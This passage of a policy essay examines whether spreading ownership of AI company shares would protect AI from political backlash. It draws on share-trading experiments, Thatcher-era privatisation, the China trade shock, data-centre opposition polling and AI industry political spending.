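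People who traded real shares with real money moved to the right on questions such as inequality and how much luck matters to success. The shift equalled 11% to 14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. Trading baseball assets had a smaller effect that could have been chance, and trading with pretend money had no detectable effect. The results varied little with how well people's investments performed. The share traders also became 7.5 points more likely to support letting people invest their National Insurance savings, which fund the state pension, in the stock market. Their support for spending on unemployment benefits did not change.

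A £50 stake could not replace anyone's pay, so shares can influence politics without compensating anybody. This casts some doubt on the idea that AI needs broad and substantial ownership to keep its public support, because many people with very small holdings might be enough. But the participants in both experiments had to think about their shares every week, while most American savers hold shares through a default fund they rarely look at. Neither experiment asked about AI.

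Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila, 2013) examines an accident of company law in Finland that turned tens of thousands of customers into shareholders when the firms they owned listed on the stock market. According to the published version, the right-of-centre vote in the affected areas then rose by 1.7 to 2.7 points. Conversions that did not involve a listing helped rule out the windfall itself as the explanation.

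In *Does the Accumulation of Assets Shape Voting Preferences?*, Robinson, Vasilopoulos and Vasilopoulou (2025) followed the same British people for 11 years and found that their support for the Conservatives did not rise or fall with their assets. The study covers assets of all kinds, and adding to existing savings may change a person's politics less than buying a first share.

Research on Australian voters, summarised by the London School of Economics, may explain some of the disagreement. It found that assets influenced people's votes only when they thought the main parties had different policies, and that shares mattered more than homes. American voters don't yet see a clear choice between the parties on AI, and Fortune reported that they have little confidence in either party to manage it. Even voters who understood that they owned part of Nvidia might not know which party would protect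 their stake.

### What Britain's privatisations did

Margaret Thatcher's governments tried to spread share ownership in the 1980s by selling state companies such as British Telecom and British Gas, usually at prices that gave small buyers a quick profit. They hoped the new owners would become loyal to the market and to the Conservatives. The number of individual shareholders rose from about 3 million in 1979 to around 11 million in the early 1990s. But the part of the stock market that individuals held directly fell over roughly the same period, from more than a quarter to about a fifth, because pension funds and other institutions grew faster.

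Peter Saunders reported in *Privatization, Share Ownership and Voting* (1995) that 57% of 828 people surveyed in 1989 opposed the government's privatisation policies and less than a quarter supported them. Yet he concluded from the evidence on voting that Labour, which opposed the sales, lost votes over them. Perhaps people who had made money on their shares cared enough to change their vote, while most opponents cared more about other issues. Researchers at the time disagreed about how large the effect was, partly because many of the buyers already leaned Conservative.

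Privatisation did not become popular, whatever the Conservatives gained from it. In later polling cited by the New Statesman, 83% of voters wanted to renationalise water and 77% electricity and gas. By then many of the small buyers had sold their shares, but everyone still paid the bills. A one-off gift of AI shares could also fail to make AI popular if people sell them and then see only AI's drawbacks.

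### What happened with trade

American trade with China is the closest recent case of an economic change that helped the country on average but badly hurt particular groups of workers. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi compared places whose industries faced different amounts of competition from Chinese imports. They used the growth of China's exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of China's growth from changes in American demand.

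Counties that faced more competition moved towards the Republican candidate in presidential elections between 2000 and 2016. In congressional elections, mostly white areas became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while mostly minority areas became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. So people who suffered the same kind of loss moved in opposite political directions. People who lose out from AI might also fail to unite behind one policy.

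The backlash against trade with China eventually changed US trade policy. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the United States imposed large tariffs on its goods in 2018. Trade's gains were spread more widely than AI profits are, because nearly all shoppers bought cheaper goods. The backlash happened anyway, which casts doubt on the idea that spreading AI's gains more widely would be enough to protect AI from one.

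Workers who lost out received little compensation. An earlier study by Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that areas more exposed to Chinese imports lost about $549 a year in income per adult relative to less exposed areas, and received about $58 per person in additional government benefits. The main federal programme for these workers, Trade Adjustment Assistance, dates from 1962 but approved no workers' applications until 1969. It included the wage insurance that had worked well for older workers, but Congress let the programme's authority to accept new applications lapse in 2022.

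Even limited help may have affected votes. In a 2011 paper, *Costly Jobs*, Margalit found that job losses caused by foreign competition reduced President George W. Bush's 2004 vote more than other job losses did. The effect was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for assistance. This is the best evidence that compensating people who lose work can soften a political backlash, but it concerns targeted help, not company shares. It also covers only one election, and the areas that received more help may have differed in other ways.

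### Data centres and the 2026 elections

Opposition to AI has had its clearest effect on data centres. Citizens blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, as many as in all of 2025, according to the research group Data Center Watch, cited by Lichtenberg. In July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres.

In a Gallup poll in May, seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre in their area. In a Politico poll in July, about 60% said the projects cost more than they give back, and only 16% thought they benefited both the local area and the country. The share who believed data centres raise electricity bills had risen from 43% in January to nearly 60%. In a Verasight poll in June, 54% of adults said they were worried about the effects of data centres on health.

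Lichtenberg sees these polls as evidence that the public has recognised who wins and who loses from AI. That may be true, but the questions were about bills and local benefits. A data centre that raised a family's electricity bill by $10 a month would cost the family $120 a year. In the earlier example where AI adds $1 trillion a year to profits, an average household in the poorer half would receive at most about $280 a year through its shares. Few people would compare the two amounts. It would be much simpler for a state to make data centres pay for the extra power lines and generators they need, and if bills are the main grievance, that would help more than changing who owns Nvidia.

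Lichtenberg reported that by August, Democratic candidates in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania were running midterm ads against data centres, and some Republicans were quietly backing away from policies they had supported. The Democrats did well in November, and investors sold AI shares partly because they feared new regulation.

Treating the result as a vote on AI would be a mistake. In Verasight's June survey, 58% of adults said President Trump's policies had made their finances worse, compared with 25% who said the same of AI companies.

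State AI laws deal mostly with safety and little with money. The laws that California and New York passed in 2025 require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they give the public no claim on the profits.

### Can owners protect AI without broad support?

Concentrated ownership could also help protect AI companies politically. If a policy would cost 100 million people $50 each and a few firms $5 billion in total, each firm has far more reason to lobby against it than each person does. The economist Mancur Olson made this point in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Spreading the ownership of AI companies more thinly would give more people a small reason to defend them, but would leave fewer owners with enough at stake to lobby.

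The industry has already put a lot of money into politics. Leading the Future, a political group that backs candidates who favour light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By comparison, Nvidia earns $100 million in under four hours at its latest rate of profit. Meta set up its own groups for state elections.

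The cryptocurrency industry showed that political spending can help an industry win the laws it wants even when most people have never owned its product. Its main political groups spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections, and in July 2025 Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the dollar. Fewer than one in five American adults had ever owned or used cryptocurrency.

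But the owners of AI companies do not all want the same thing. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. The industry's political spending has also failed at least once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal, popular with much of the industry, that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. President Trump later ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry some of what it had wanted without a vote in Congress.

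The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies usually get their way on issues that few voters follow, but lose that advantage when an issue becomes prominent. Most voters never thought about stablecoins, but 68% of adults told Verasight in June that they had seen news about AI at least once a week in the past month.

High earners' opinions may matter most, since they vote and donate more than other people. Their jobs are among the most exposed to AI, but they also own most of the stock. The top fifth of earners have $49.8 trillion of stock and earn $8.3 trillion a year from work, according to Morgan Stanley figures that Lichtenberg cites. The bank calculated that a household in this group needs its portfolio to rise by only 4% to make up for a 1% fall in pay. The bottom two-fifths have $1.7 trillion of stock and $1.8 trillion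 of pay, so by the same arithmetic their shares would have to rise by about 25%. If AI began to cut professional salaries, many of the people best able to organise against it would have a financial reason not to.

AI companies have less protection in local politics than in national politics. A data centre needs land, power and usually permission from a town or county, and a few hundred angry residents at a public meeting can matter more than a national advertising campaign. Residents blocked or delayed $130 billion of projects in early 2026, equal to a fifth of the $650 billion that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google planned to spend, according to Bloomberg. Companies can move some of those projects to places that want them, and a delay costs far less than a cancellation. But each move takes time, and the chips for a delayed data centre lose value in the meantime.
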